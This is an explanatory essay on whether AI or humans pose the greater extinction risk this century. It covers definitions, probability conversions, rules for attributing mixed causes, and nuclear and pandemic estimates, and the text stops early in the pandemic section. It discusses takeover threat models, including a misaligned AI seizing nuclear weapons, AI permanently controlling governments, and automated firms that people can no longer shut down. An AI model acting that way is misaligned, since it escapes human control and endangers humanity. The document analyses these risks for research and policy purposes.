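# Whether AI or Humans Pose the Greater Extinction Risk over the Next Century, and How the Comparison Is Made

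## What is being compared when AI and humans are weighed as causes of extinction?

Human extinction is the death of every human. People who study how it could happen usually sort the causes into natural events such as asteroid impacts, human acts such as nuclear war, and, separately, artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act against their builders' wishes. Since the 1990s, philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers have estimated the probabilities of these causes, usually for the next hundred years or the years up to 2100. Many of these estimates rank AI highest. In *The Precipice* (2020), for example, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from AI at one in ten and the risk from nuclear war at one in a thousand. To judge such a ranking, a reader needs to know which outcome is being estimated, what kind of probability is used, what period it covers and how deaths are assigned to causes.

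### How the comparison arose

Nuclear weapons were the first of these worries. Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell warned in the 1950s that such weapons could end the species, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) recount in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction over the next five centuries at 30% or more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew on Leslie in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he listed the ways in which intelligent life on Earth might come to a sudden end, roughly in order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, a badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far cleverer than people but with the wrong goals), and an engineered virus. He offered the order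 only as a basis for discussion. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement asking that reducing the risk of extinction from AI be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than 350 AI experts and public figures signed it, by the count in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024). The signatories did not say which of the three dangers was worst, but others have since compared AI with other dangers directly. In September 2026 Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quoted Jacob Coxon of the AI company Anthropic, who had written that "No other human activity poses this level of danger", and Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, who considers doom from AI much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

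### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

LeCun and Coxon may have meant different events. Writers on the subject discuss at least three outcomes, and "doom" can mean any of them.

Extinction is the simplest outcome to define, though even here studies differ. A large 2022 forecasting tournament, described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction, even if a few thousand people survived on remote islands. The tournament also asked about a global catastrophe, which its lead author, Ezra Karger, defined in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* as the death of at least 10% of the world's people within five years. With about eight billion people alive, that threshold is some 800 million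 deaths, and perhaps no event in recorded history has met it. The blog post *the extinction tournament* points out that the Black Death and the conquests of Genghis Khan each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades.

Existential catastrophe is the broadest notion and the hardest to define. Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions include a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a worldwide tyranny that never ends. Ord complained in *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord (2018)* that people often hear "existential" as a synonym for extinction, and Greaves considers and rejects that definition in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Ord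 groups these outcomes together because humanity cannot let even one happen, and so cannot learn to avoid them by trial and error.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) uses an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why extinction is treated separately from a disaster that kills almost everyone. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. He believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war.

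Three hypothetical cases show how much the definitions differ. In the first, a war kills a third of humanity, about 2.7 billion people, within two years, and the survivors rebuild. In the second, AI systems permanently take control of the world's governments, armies and industry but leave people alive. In the third, everyone dies within a year.

| Case | Extinction | Existential catastrophe | Global catastrophe |
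|---|---|---|---|
| War kills a third of humanity; survivors rebuild | No | No | Yes |
| Permanent AI takeover; people live on | No | Yes | No |
| Everyone dies within a year | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The choice of outcome therefore biases the comparison before anyone estimates the risks. Asking about existential catastrophe raises the risk attributed to AI, because it includes takeovers that kill no one. If the question is about global catastrophe, it also covers wars and plagues that most people survive, which mainly raise the risk attributed to humans.

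Authors often lose these distinctions when they cite someone else's number. Ord's table gives his estimates of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, as *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* correctly says. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) restates his total of one in six (about 17%) as the probability of human extinction by 2100, which changes both the outcome and the end date. It then compares this with 5% from the forecasting site Metaculus (as of March 2026) for extinction or something close to it. Part of the gap between 17% and 5% may be real disagreement, but some of it could come from the difference between the questions. The term "p(doom)" is itself a common shorthand for a person's probability that AI ends in disaster. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), that disaster may be extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation,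 depending on the speaker.

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, since he would not regard it as a disaster if our descendants changed into something better. But a machine civilisation would also originate on Earth, so if AI systems killed every human and carried on by themselves, one could argue that "humanity" in this sense had survived. The event would then be an existential catastrophe only if the machines made nothing worthwhile of the future. The biological meaning, under which extinction has happened when no humans are left, is more useful for comparing AI with nuclear war.

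### What kind of probability this is

A one-in-six chance is easy to understand for a die, because over many throws a three comes up about a sixth of the time. Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?*, extends this to weather forecasts, where one can check how often it rained on the days when a forecaster gave a one-in-six chance of rain. One cannot check a probability of extinction this way, because extinction happens at most once and would leave nobody to record it.

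The numbers in this field are credences, which express how strongly a person believes that something will happen. Bostrom asks for the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence now available. In his example, entering a cave that may have a hungry lion in it is risky for someone who cannot tell, even if the cave is in fact empty. He also counts the first atomic bomb test as the first existential risk that humans created, because some of the people involved feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and there was some reasonable probability of disaster given what was known then. Physicists now know that it could not have done so. A credence can therefore change when nothing in the world has changed except what people know.

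A reasonable credence also has to allow for mistakes in the analysis, and for very small risks this allowance can be most of the total. Suppose the calculated chance of some disaster is one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a fatal error, and in those cases the disaster has a one-in-a-hundred chance. The possibility of error then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the calculated figure.

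Some of the best-known people who give such estimates have little confidence in them. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist whose own figure for AI is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers a number is making a wild guess, according to Axios. Stern, a data scientist, would read Ord's table only as a ranking, since nobody can test whether the values are right. That reading seems to discard slightly too much information. Someone who gives AI 10% and nuclear war 0.1% believes the risk from AI is about a hundred times as large, which is a stronger claim than ranking AI first. Ord himself asks readers to trust only the order of magnitude.

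Estimates of extinction risk come from three kinds of methods. Researchers can count past events and assume that similar ones will continue at a similar rate. They can break a scenario into steps, estimate the chance of each step given the ones before it, and multiply those chances. Or they can survey AI researchers, specialists in other dangers, or forecasters with a good record, and report the typical answer.

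The way to estimate an extinction risk depends on whether there are past events to count. Stern reports that Jean-Marc Salotti used the history of impacts on the Moon to put the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike in the next century at about one in 300 million. Ord's estimate is one in a million, about 300 times higher, so estimates can differ widely even when there is a record. There are no past AI takeovers to count, so anyone who compares the two risks is comparing a measured rate with a judgement, even if both appear as percentages in the same table.

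### A year's risk and a century's

Estimates used for "the next century" cover different periods. Ord's runs from 2020 to about 2120, while the 2022 tournament stopped at 2100, now 74 years away. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) used the words "within the next 100 years" in one version of its question and gave no date in another. Both versions asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the answers cover more than extinction. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, but he gave no date.

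To compare figures for different periods one needs to convert them. Let p be the probability of extinction in any one year, and suppose it is the same every year. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through a hundred years in a row is that number multiplied by itself a hundred times. Extinction at some point in the century is whatever remains:

century risk = 1 − (1 − p)^100

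If the yearly risk p is 0.1%, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so the century risk is 9.5%. Adding the hundred yearly risks would give 10%, which is slightly too high because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the years before. The error becomes serious at higher risks. At 1% a year, the century risk is 63%, although the yearly risks add up to 100%. The total also depends on the end date, and a yearly risk of 0.1% comes to only 7.1% over the 74 years to 2100.

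The formula can also convert a risk over several centuries into a risk per century. Leslie's 30% over five centuries corresponds to about 7% per century, which is well below Ord's one in six, even though the original figure looks higher.

Assuming a constant yearly risk is convenient but often wrong. A risk of 1% a year for ten years, followed by no risk, gives a century total of 9.6%, almost the same as 0.1% a year throughout. People who expect AI to be dangerous for a short time, until people either lose control of it or learn to keep control, have something like the ten-year pattern in mind. When the risk changes, the chance of surviving the century is found by multiplying the survival chances for each year, each with its own p. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a simple version of this approach for engineered pandemics. It sets the extinction risk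 at zero until the necessary biotechnology exists, then spreads the tournament's forecasts evenly over the remaining years to 2100. This gives 0.00016% a year using the forecasts of superforecasters (people with a proven record on short-term questions) and 0.023% using those of specialists, more than a hundred times as much.

### Which causes go in which column

Natural causes of extinction include asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and diseases that nobody designed. They play little part in the argument about AI because humanity has lived with them for a very long time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) puts their total risk at no more than about 1% per century, because none of them has wiped out humanity in the last hundred centuries.

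Human self-destruction is extinction that people bring about by any means other than AI acting on its own. It includes nuclear war and engineered pathogens, whether someone releases them on purpose or by accident. It also includes environmental damage, although Bostrom placed runaway global warming last on his list of sudden ways humanity could end and left out biodiversity loss as too unlikely to cause extinction. The category should also include technologies that do not exist yet or that nobody has thought of. Bostrom's candidates were self-replicating nanomachines and physics experiments that go wrong.

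In AI-caused extinction, AI systems acting against human intentions are the main agent. The standard worry is about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers and users did not intend.

The human side of the comparison includes many causes and the AI side only one, so "AI is the greatest risk" can mean that AI is more likely to cause extinction than any single human cause, or more likely than all of them combined. If AI had a 4% chance of ending humanity this century and four independent human causes had a 2% chance each, AI would be twice as likely as any one of them to cause extinction. But the four human causes together would have a nearly 8% chance, about twice that of AI.

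The two categories also overlap more than the definitions suggest. People build AI systems, and both Bostrom and *ARCHES* class AI with other human-made dangers. If a terrorist designs a virus with a chatbot's help, that is misuse, and the definitions above count it as human self-destruction because a person intended the harm. Ord uses the term "risk factor" for a condition that would not cause extinction by itself but makes other disasters more likely. The usual example is a war between great powers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI was already a risk factor in 2022, for instance because rivalry over it could push states towards armed conflict. If such a conflict turned nuclear and killed everyone, people would have built the weapons and decided to use them, but AI would be part of the cause.

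## Whose risk is it when people and AI systems both contribute?

If rivalry over AI leads two countries into nuclear war, one person may count the war as a human risk, because people decide to fire the missiles. Another may count it as an AI risk, because the countries would have stayed at peace without that rivalry. These two people could agree on every fact, and even on the probability of every way humanity might end, and still disagree about whether AI or people pose the greater risk, because they classify the mixed cases differently.

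### Five mixed cases

**A pathogen designed with AI help.** A terrorist wants to kill as many people as possible but lacks the training to make a virus that would do it. An AI system suggests changes to a known virus and helps him fix the experiments that fail. He then releases the result. (How much AI really helps or hinders such people is a matter for evidence, and the case simply assumes that it helped.)

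**A race for AI could set off a war.** *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how. Governments cannot count AI capability the way they count each other's planes and missiles, so two rivals may both believe they would win. A government may also have a reason to attack early if it fears that its rival will soon have an AI that can find its submarines and mobile launchers, which would make its nuclear deterrent worthless. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would defeat such an AI, but Rendall and his co-authors point out that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

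**An AI system could kill people with weapons that humans made.** A misaligned system might take control of a nuclear arsenal and use it. Or a government might let an AI make the launch decision because a crisis leaves too little time for people to decide, and the AI might mistake a false alarm for an attack. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, which they think might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

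**A small group could use obedient AI to seize power.** A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. AI systems that follow orders could replace them. This would lead to extinction only if the new rulers then killed everyone, including themselves.

In *TASRA*, the computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023) tell a story called the "Production Web", in which control passes slowly from people to automated companies without anyone choosing it. Companies buy software to help managers make decisions, and the managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Firms that insist on keeping people can't match their competitors' prices. Eventually, automated companies in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing trade mostly with one another and need nothing from anyone else. They pursue a mixture of profit, size and market share that they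 learned by imitating human executives. By the time people see that these goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies for their basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, although no person or machine ever decides to harm humanity.

### Four ways to assign the blame

The simplest rule assigns the risk to whoever acted last. The terrorist released the virus and the generals fired the missiles, so those two cases count as human risks. When an AI system launches the weapons itself, the case counts as an AI risk. This rule is easy to apply, but the result can depend on details that hardly seem to matter. Suppose the race for AI leads to the same crisis between the same two countries, except that one of them has automated its launch decision. The war would then count as an AI risk instead of a human one.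 The rule is also awkward for the coup, where the last to act may be a drone following orders. One could treat an obedient drone as a tool and attribute the coup to the person who gave the order, but that replaces the rule about last acts with a rule about intentions.

A rule based on intention works well for the coup and the pathogen, because in both cases people wanted the result and AI helped them get it. The rule also assigns to AI the case in which a misaligned system seizes an arsenal, if we accept that a machine can have intentions. It need not have a mind to meet the definition in use here. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) calls a risk intentional if it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", which can be true of an AI system. The rule works less well when nobody intended the disaster. Leaders who start a nuclear war intend to fight but presumably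 do not intend to end the species, and in the Production Web neither people nor AI systems intend that outcome. The rule therefore needs a third category for disasters that nobody intended, and that category may be large.

Another test is whether the catastrophe would have happened without AI. Lawyers use a similar "but for" test, which counts an act as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. All five cases, as described, count as AI risk under this test. That seems wrong in the terrorist's case, since he was the one who wanted to kill everyone. The test is still the right one for someone who wants to know how much safer a world without advanced AI would be, but it requires a guess about what would happen in that world. The terrorist might have found a human expert to help him, and the two countries might have gone to war over something else.

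The last option is to divide the risk among the contributors. A standard method from game theory, the Shapley value, considers every order in which they could join and averages what each one adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a terrorist would have 1 chance in 1,000 of succeeding alone and 100 in 1,000 with an AI system's help, and that the AI would never attack by itself. If the terrorist comes first, he adds 1 and the AI adds 99. If the AI comes first, it adds nothing and he adds 100. The averages are 50.5 for the terrorist and 49.5 for the AI, so they share the risk almost equally, even though the AI's help made his success 100 times as likely. This split seems reasonable, but it depends on who is counted as a contributor. If the war in the race example needed two governments, their arms makers (counted as one) and AI, and all four are counted, AI's share falls to a quarter.

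| Case | Who acted last | Whose intention | Would it have happened without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen designed with AI help | People | People | No, so AI |
| War set off by an AI race | People, unless an AI controls the launch | People for the war, nobody for extinction | No, so AI |
| AI kills with human-made weapons | AI | AI, or nobody if it misread an alarm | No, so AI |
| Coup with obedient AI | People, or AI if its drones count as actors | People | No, so AI |
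| Slow transfer of control | AI | Nobody | No, so AI |

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the risk of extinction over the next century is 10%, divided among five mutually exclusive causes, so their percentages can be added. To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out the coup and the slow transfer of control.

| Cause of extinction (invented figures) | Percentage points | Last actor | "Not without AI" | Equal shares |
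|---|---|---|---|---|
| War without AI | 3 | Humans | Humans | Humans |
| Pathogen without AI | 1 | Humans | Humans | Humans |
| Pathogen designed by people with AI help | 2 | Humans | AI | 1 each |
| War caused by an AI race | 1 | Humans | AI | 0.5 each |
| AI acting on its own | 3 | AI | AI | AI |
| **Total, humans to AI** | **10** | **7 to 3** | **4 to 6** | **5.5 to 4.5** |

Assigning each risk to the last actor gives humans more than twice as much risk as AI, while the "not without AI" rule gives AI more, by 6 points to 4. The results differ only because the two rules assign the 3 points of mixed risk differently. The underlying probabilities are the same.

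The intention rule also gives 7 to 3 if it only requires that somebody meant to start the war or release the pathogen. A stricter version would require that somebody intended extinction itself, so the 4 points for war would go to nobody. If the people who released each pathogen meant to kill everyone, and the AI system did too, humans and AI would tie at 3 points each.

For shared credit, let *s* be the fraction of the mixed risk that goes to AI. AI then has 3 + 3*s* points and humans have 7 − 3*s*, so AI is the greater risk only if *s* is more than two-thirds. A share that large is hard to justify, because a person chose to release the pathogen and governments chose to fight the war that the race led to.

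AI's lead under the "not without AI" rule is not very secure either. If half of the risk from AI-assisted pathogens would have existed anyway, because the terrorists would have found other help, 1 point moves from AI back to humans and the two are tied at 5 points each.

Mixed cases also lead to double counting when specialists each estimate the risk from their own subject. A nuclear specialist would report 4 points, counting both kinds of war, and a specialist in biological weapons would report 3. An AI specialist who includes everything that depends on AI would report 6. These estimates add up to 13 points, although the total risk is only 10, because the 3 mixed points appear twice. Anyone who assembles a table of risks from separate experts has to check for this.

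### AI as a risk factor

Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that makes other disasters more likely, offers a way to distinguish between cases where people and AI both contribute. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that his definition also covers anything that weakens humanity's ability to respond, so AI could add to the risk without starting a war or helping a terrorist. They suggest that an "AI cold war" might make international cooperation harder and divert money and attention from other existential risks.

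They also use Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's distinction between three kinds of AI risk. The pathogen and the coup are examples of misuse. An accident is harm from a fault or oversight that makes a system behave in unexpected ways, as when an automated launch system misreads an alarm. Structural risk comes from how AI changes the conditions in which people and states act. The Production Web and the war that results from a race are both structural risks, and looking for a culprit works least well for this kind.

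In the worked example, AI is a direct source of 3 points of risk and a risk factor for another 3. One could report the result in three lines, so that readers can apply whichever rule they prefer: 4 points from people without AI, 3 from people and AI together, and 3 from AI on its own. Readers can't do this with a single figure for "AI risk", which might be 3, 4.5 or 6 depending on how the shared points are counted. AI's contribution as a risk factor can also be negative, for example if it helps doctors detect an outbreak early or helps governments monitor an arms treaty.

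Human weapons can be a risk factor for AI-caused extinction in the same way. Large nuclear arsenals would make it easier for an AI system to kill everyone if it tried to. Some of the 3 points that the example gives to AI alone may therefore depend on weapons that people built to use against each other.

### How published taxonomies classify the causes

Critch and Russell classify large-scale harms from AI by accountability. They borrow fault trees, which safety engineers use to try to cover every way a system can fail, and ask up to five yes-or-no questions about the people who made the technology. If no unified group is accountable for creating it, the harm is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility". If there is such a group, the next questions are whether it expected a major effect on society, expected a substantial risk, intended harm, and acted for a state. The answers lead to the other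 five types: effects bigger than expected, effects worse than expected, willful indifference, criminal weaponization and state weaponization.

The Production Web is one of their illustrations of Type 1. They also give a real example, the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage.

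None of the five questions is about whether an AI system is to blame. A misaligned AI that killed everyone would count as "worse than expected" if its makers had thought it safe. If they had believed it posed a substantial risk and built it anyway, it would count as "willful indifference", even if they had worked hard to reduce the risk. The pathogen is harder to classify, because the questions are about what the creators intended, and the company behind the terrorist's chatbot did not intend any harm. But Critch and Russell discuss delivery drones that criminals adapt to carry explosives under "criminal weaponization", so they would probably put the pathogen there too.

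The AI Risk Repository, a database led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has a category for AI as a cause. Slattery and his co-authors collected risks from existing lists and coded each by the entity that caused it, by intent, and by whether it arose before or after deployment. The team added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories in December 2025, according to the repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The March 2026 version of their paper lists a total of 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

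The coders had enough information to classify 1,480 of these risks by cause. They attributed 42% to AI systems, 38% to humans and 21% to neither alone, either because the harm came from people and AI interacting or because the source was unclear. (The total is 101% because of rounding.) Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%, and for the rest the intent was unclear from the sources.

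Some of the database's categories are close to the five mixed cases:

| Category in the database | Similar case | Human | AI | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Pathogen designed with AI help | 76% | 14% | 10% |
| Competitive dynamics | War set off by an AI race | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | AI kills with human-made weapons | 8% | 74% | 18% |
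| Power centralization | Coup with obedient AI | 69% | 6% | 25% |
| Loss of human agency | Slow transfer of control | 26% | 24% | 50% |

These percentages are shares of written descriptions, not probabilities, so a danger that many authors mention may still be unlikely. The competitive dynamics category contains only about 1% of the risks, so its figures are based on a couple of dozen entries at most. Slattery and colleagues also have not tested whether people outside the team would code the risks the same way.

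When a person uses AI as a weapon or to gain power, most authors describe the person as the cause, which agrees with the rules about last actors and intentions. Half of the entries on gradual loss of control went into the "other" column. Neither the authors nor the coders use the "not without AI" rule, which would have put close to 100% of the entries in the AI column, because every entry in the database is a risk from AI.

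The coders themselves had trouble with the idea of a cause. They began with a scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that separated internal from external causes, but found "cause" too broad and replaced it with "actor". An outside expert objected that "actor" failed to distinguish AI agents from AI tools, since a gun used to kill someone is not called an actor. The team settled on "entity", which avoids this problem but doesn't settle when an AI system stops being a tool. They acknowledge that choosing between human and AI is a simplification, since many risks come from the interaction between the two.

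### If people build AI, is all AI risk human risk?

A more basic objection to the comparison is that all AI risk is human risk, because people design AI systems, pay for them and decide to switch them on. If one of those systems kills everyone, humanity has destroyed itself with a machine, just as it would have done with a bomb. On this view, the invented example should read 10 to 0, and asking whether AI or humans are more dangerous makes no more sense than asking whether nuclear weapons or humans are.

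The objection is largely right about responsibility. Critch and Russell's questions place accountability on people throughout, and a company that built a system it believed might kill everyone could hardly blame the system. The objection also corrects the "not without AI" rule. None of the catastrophes that make up the 10 points would have happened without people, including those behind the 6 points that would not have happened without AI. People and AI can both be necessary for the same disaster, so a high score for AI does not reduce the score for people.

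But tracing every cause back to its origin removes distinctions that people need. By the same reasoning, one could call nuclear war a natural risk, since evolution produced the people who fight it. People also don't always control what they make. Critch and Russell compare AI to colonies that first depended on a home country and later became strong enough to revolt, and to the oil industry, which people built and now find very hard to regulate or shut down. A bomb stays where it is until someone uses it, whereas the fear is that misaligned AI would act against the wishes of the people in charge of it.

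The better reason for keeping the distinction between human and AI causes is that it helps with prevention. Critch and Russell say that a classification is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. They give the example of sorting dangers by whether they arise on a prime-numbered day of the month, which would cover every case but do neither. The distinction between human and AI causes is useful because the remedies differ. Slattery and colleagues suggest, for example, that regulators could use training requirements for risks from human decisions and technical standards for risks from AI systems.

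With the invented figures, different remedies reduce different parts of the risk. Stopping AI systems from helping people design pathogens would remove up to 2 points but would not change the risk from AI acting on its own. Abolishing nuclear weapons could remove most of the 4 points of war risk, along with whatever part of the 3 points for AI acting on its own depends on those weapons. An agreement to end the race for AI would remove 1 point of war risk. It might also lower the risk from AI acting on its own, since Rendall and his co-authors expect a race to weaken safety practices.

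Making AI systems reliably obedient would remove most of the 3 points of risk from AI acting on its own. But it would not stop a terrorist whose AI system was willing to help him, and it would give a small group planning a coup the kind of AI it needs.

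## How likely are humans to destroy themselves without AI?

In the invented example, wars and pathogens that owed nothing to AI made up 4 of the 10 points of risk. Real estimates of these dangers can differ by a factor of several thousand. The disagreement is easier to follow if one splits each estimate in two:

chance of extinction = chance of the event × chance that it kills everyone

There is evidence about how likely nuclear war is, though experts dispute what it means. There is little evidence about how likely a designed pathogen is to be released, or to kill everyone if it were. Climate change is already happening, so almost all the uncertainty is about whether it could kill everyone.

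### The chance of a nuclear war

Analysts usually give the probability of nuclear war per year because, as Hellman points out in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, it makes no sense without a stated period. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper on emergency foods, gives a figure of about 1% a year for full-scale nuclear war, taken from two quantitative models. The only nuclear war so far ended in 1945, so analysts can't estimate the probability by counting wars. Instead, they study near misses, model how a launch could happen by mistake, or ask experts.

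*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) collects 60 historical incidents that might have turned into nuclear war and describes 14 routes into one, such as a deliberate first strike, a conventional war that escalates, or a false alarm that leaders believe. To get a probability from the incidents, one must judge how close each came to nuclear war, and the accounts often conflict. During the Cuban missile crisis, American forces dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In one account, its commander ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In another, the submarine never came close to firing. Some experts think many of the incidents nearly led to nuclear war, while others think none has since 1945. The paper therefore gives no probability.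 Another difficulty is that people can only study near misses in a world where the worst did not happen.

A fault tree starts from a disaster and works back to the failures that would have to combine to cause it. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) drew a fault tree for a war in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires back. In the American procedure, a warning from one sensor system leads operators to hold a conference. If a second system confirms the warning, they hold a second conference, and if they then have high confidence in the warning, they brief the president. The president would have at most half an hour to decide, and almost no time if the missile seemed to come from a nearby submarine.

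The yearly chance of war by this route is roughly the number of serious false alarms a year, multiplied by the chance that one reaches the president and the chance that the president then launches. To use invented numbers, if a serious alarm occurs every two years, one in 50 reaches the president, and one in 20 of those leads to a launch, the chance is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.05% a year. The full model adds up several routes, including a terrorist bomb that looks like an attack by the other country. Its median estimate was about 0.9% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%.

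The top of that range is 350 times the bottom. Barrett and colleagues used American records from 1977 to 1983 to estimate how often false alarms occur, and they assumed that the Russian system worked in much the same way. They had no comparable record of what leaders do when they believe an attack is coming. They had to consider two versions of the model, one in which leaders might believe an alarm in calm times and one in which they would believe it only during a crisis. The US government did not seem to have a consistent method either when RAND, an American research institute, looked into the question.

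The third approach is to ask specialists. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) asked 110 nuclear experts for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. Their median answer was 5%, or about 0.24% a year, while superforecasters said 1%. The paper also converted several older surveys to yearly rates.

| Event | Who answered | Chance per year |
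|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack | 79 security experts, 2005 | 2.2% |
| Use of nuclear weapons in combat | 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | 0.68% |
| At least 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons | 110 nuclear experts, 2024 | About 0.24% |
| Death of at least a tenth of humanity from nuclear weapons | 12 nuclear experts, 2022 | 0.11% |

The rates fall as the event gets larger, so two people who say 1% and 0.1% may be talking about wars of different sizes. This pattern is only suggestive, because different people answered in different years. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study, similarly distinguishes the first use of a nuclear weapon from the escalation that might follow.

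The yearly chance also changes with events. The median participant in the survey by Williams and colleagues thought violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double the risk, and gave such an invasion a 25% chance by 2030. Experts also believed six policies, including a secure communications network for the leaders of nuclear states, would together halve the risk.

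### Would a nuclear war kill everyone?

Most people live too far from any likely nuclear target to die in the explosions, so the greater danger is famine. Burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, where rain would not wash it out and it would block sunlight for years. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the research, describes a 2022 study in which Lili Xia and colleagues used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate the effect on the world's food. They found that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

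In the largest nuclear war modelled, 4,400 weapons kill 360 million people directly and put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Three to four years later, the world's crops yield about 90% fewer calories. By the end of the second year, 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the model have nothing to eat, which leaves about a billion survivors. The model assumes that countries stop trading food and that each divides its own supply to keep as many people alive as possible. The second assumption is probably too optimistic about governments after a nuclear war. Australia does unusually well because it grows a lot of wheat and its harvest holds up.

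Humanity would die out only if the remaining billion died as well. Some researchers are studying how these people might feed themselves. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (2023) considers which crops New Zealand could grow if all its foreign trade ended, not counting food already stored for export. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* looks for balanced diets made from foods that people could still produce under a sky darkened by 150 million tonnes of soot. It cautions that nobody knows how much industry, energy supply and trade would survive.

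Other scientists doubt that so much soot would reach the stratosphere. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate*, shows that scientists at universities and civilian laboratories tend to expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to expect much less. Ross suspects that the weapons laboratories have an interest in playing down the danger, since severe cooling would make a first strike suicidal. Even if they do, that does not show that their models of fire and smoke are wrong. Both sides largely agree that if enough soot reached the stratosphere, the whole planet would cool substantially.

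The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested, did not settle the dispute. The committee did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It found that the uncertainty grows at every step from the explosions to the famine and is especially large for the fires and for how people would behave. It thought countries would be more likely to use about half their arsenals than all of them. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in Xia's. A United Nations panel is expected to publish a study in 2027.

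The answer could change the death toll by billions, but it matters less for extinction, because a very large number of people survive even in the more pessimistic models. The 2025 review concludes that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats.

One can put the steps together with illustrative figures. A 1% chance of nuclear war each year comes to 63% over a century. Suppose that there is a 30% chance that the war is a large one and a 0.5% chance that a large war kills everyone:

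63% × 30% × 0.5% ≈ 0.1%

This matches Ord's estimate of one in a thousand, although his figure also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The calculation stops at the first war, and the total would be about 0.15% if people could fight further wars after a small one. The 1% in the paper on emergency foods already refers to full-scale war, so using it that way means dropping the 30%, which gives about 0.3%. The chance that a large war would kill everyone has the least evidence behind it. The risk for the century would be 1% if that chance were 5%, and 0.01% if it were 0.05%.

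### Engineered pandemics

Large natural epidemics have happened often enough for forecasters to estimate their rate from history. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's people. Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, report that the forecasters most often put the historical rate of epidemics that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. At that rate, the chance of another one by 2100 would be 20% to 24%. Most forecasters gave a lower chance because of vaccines, antibiotics and better general health.

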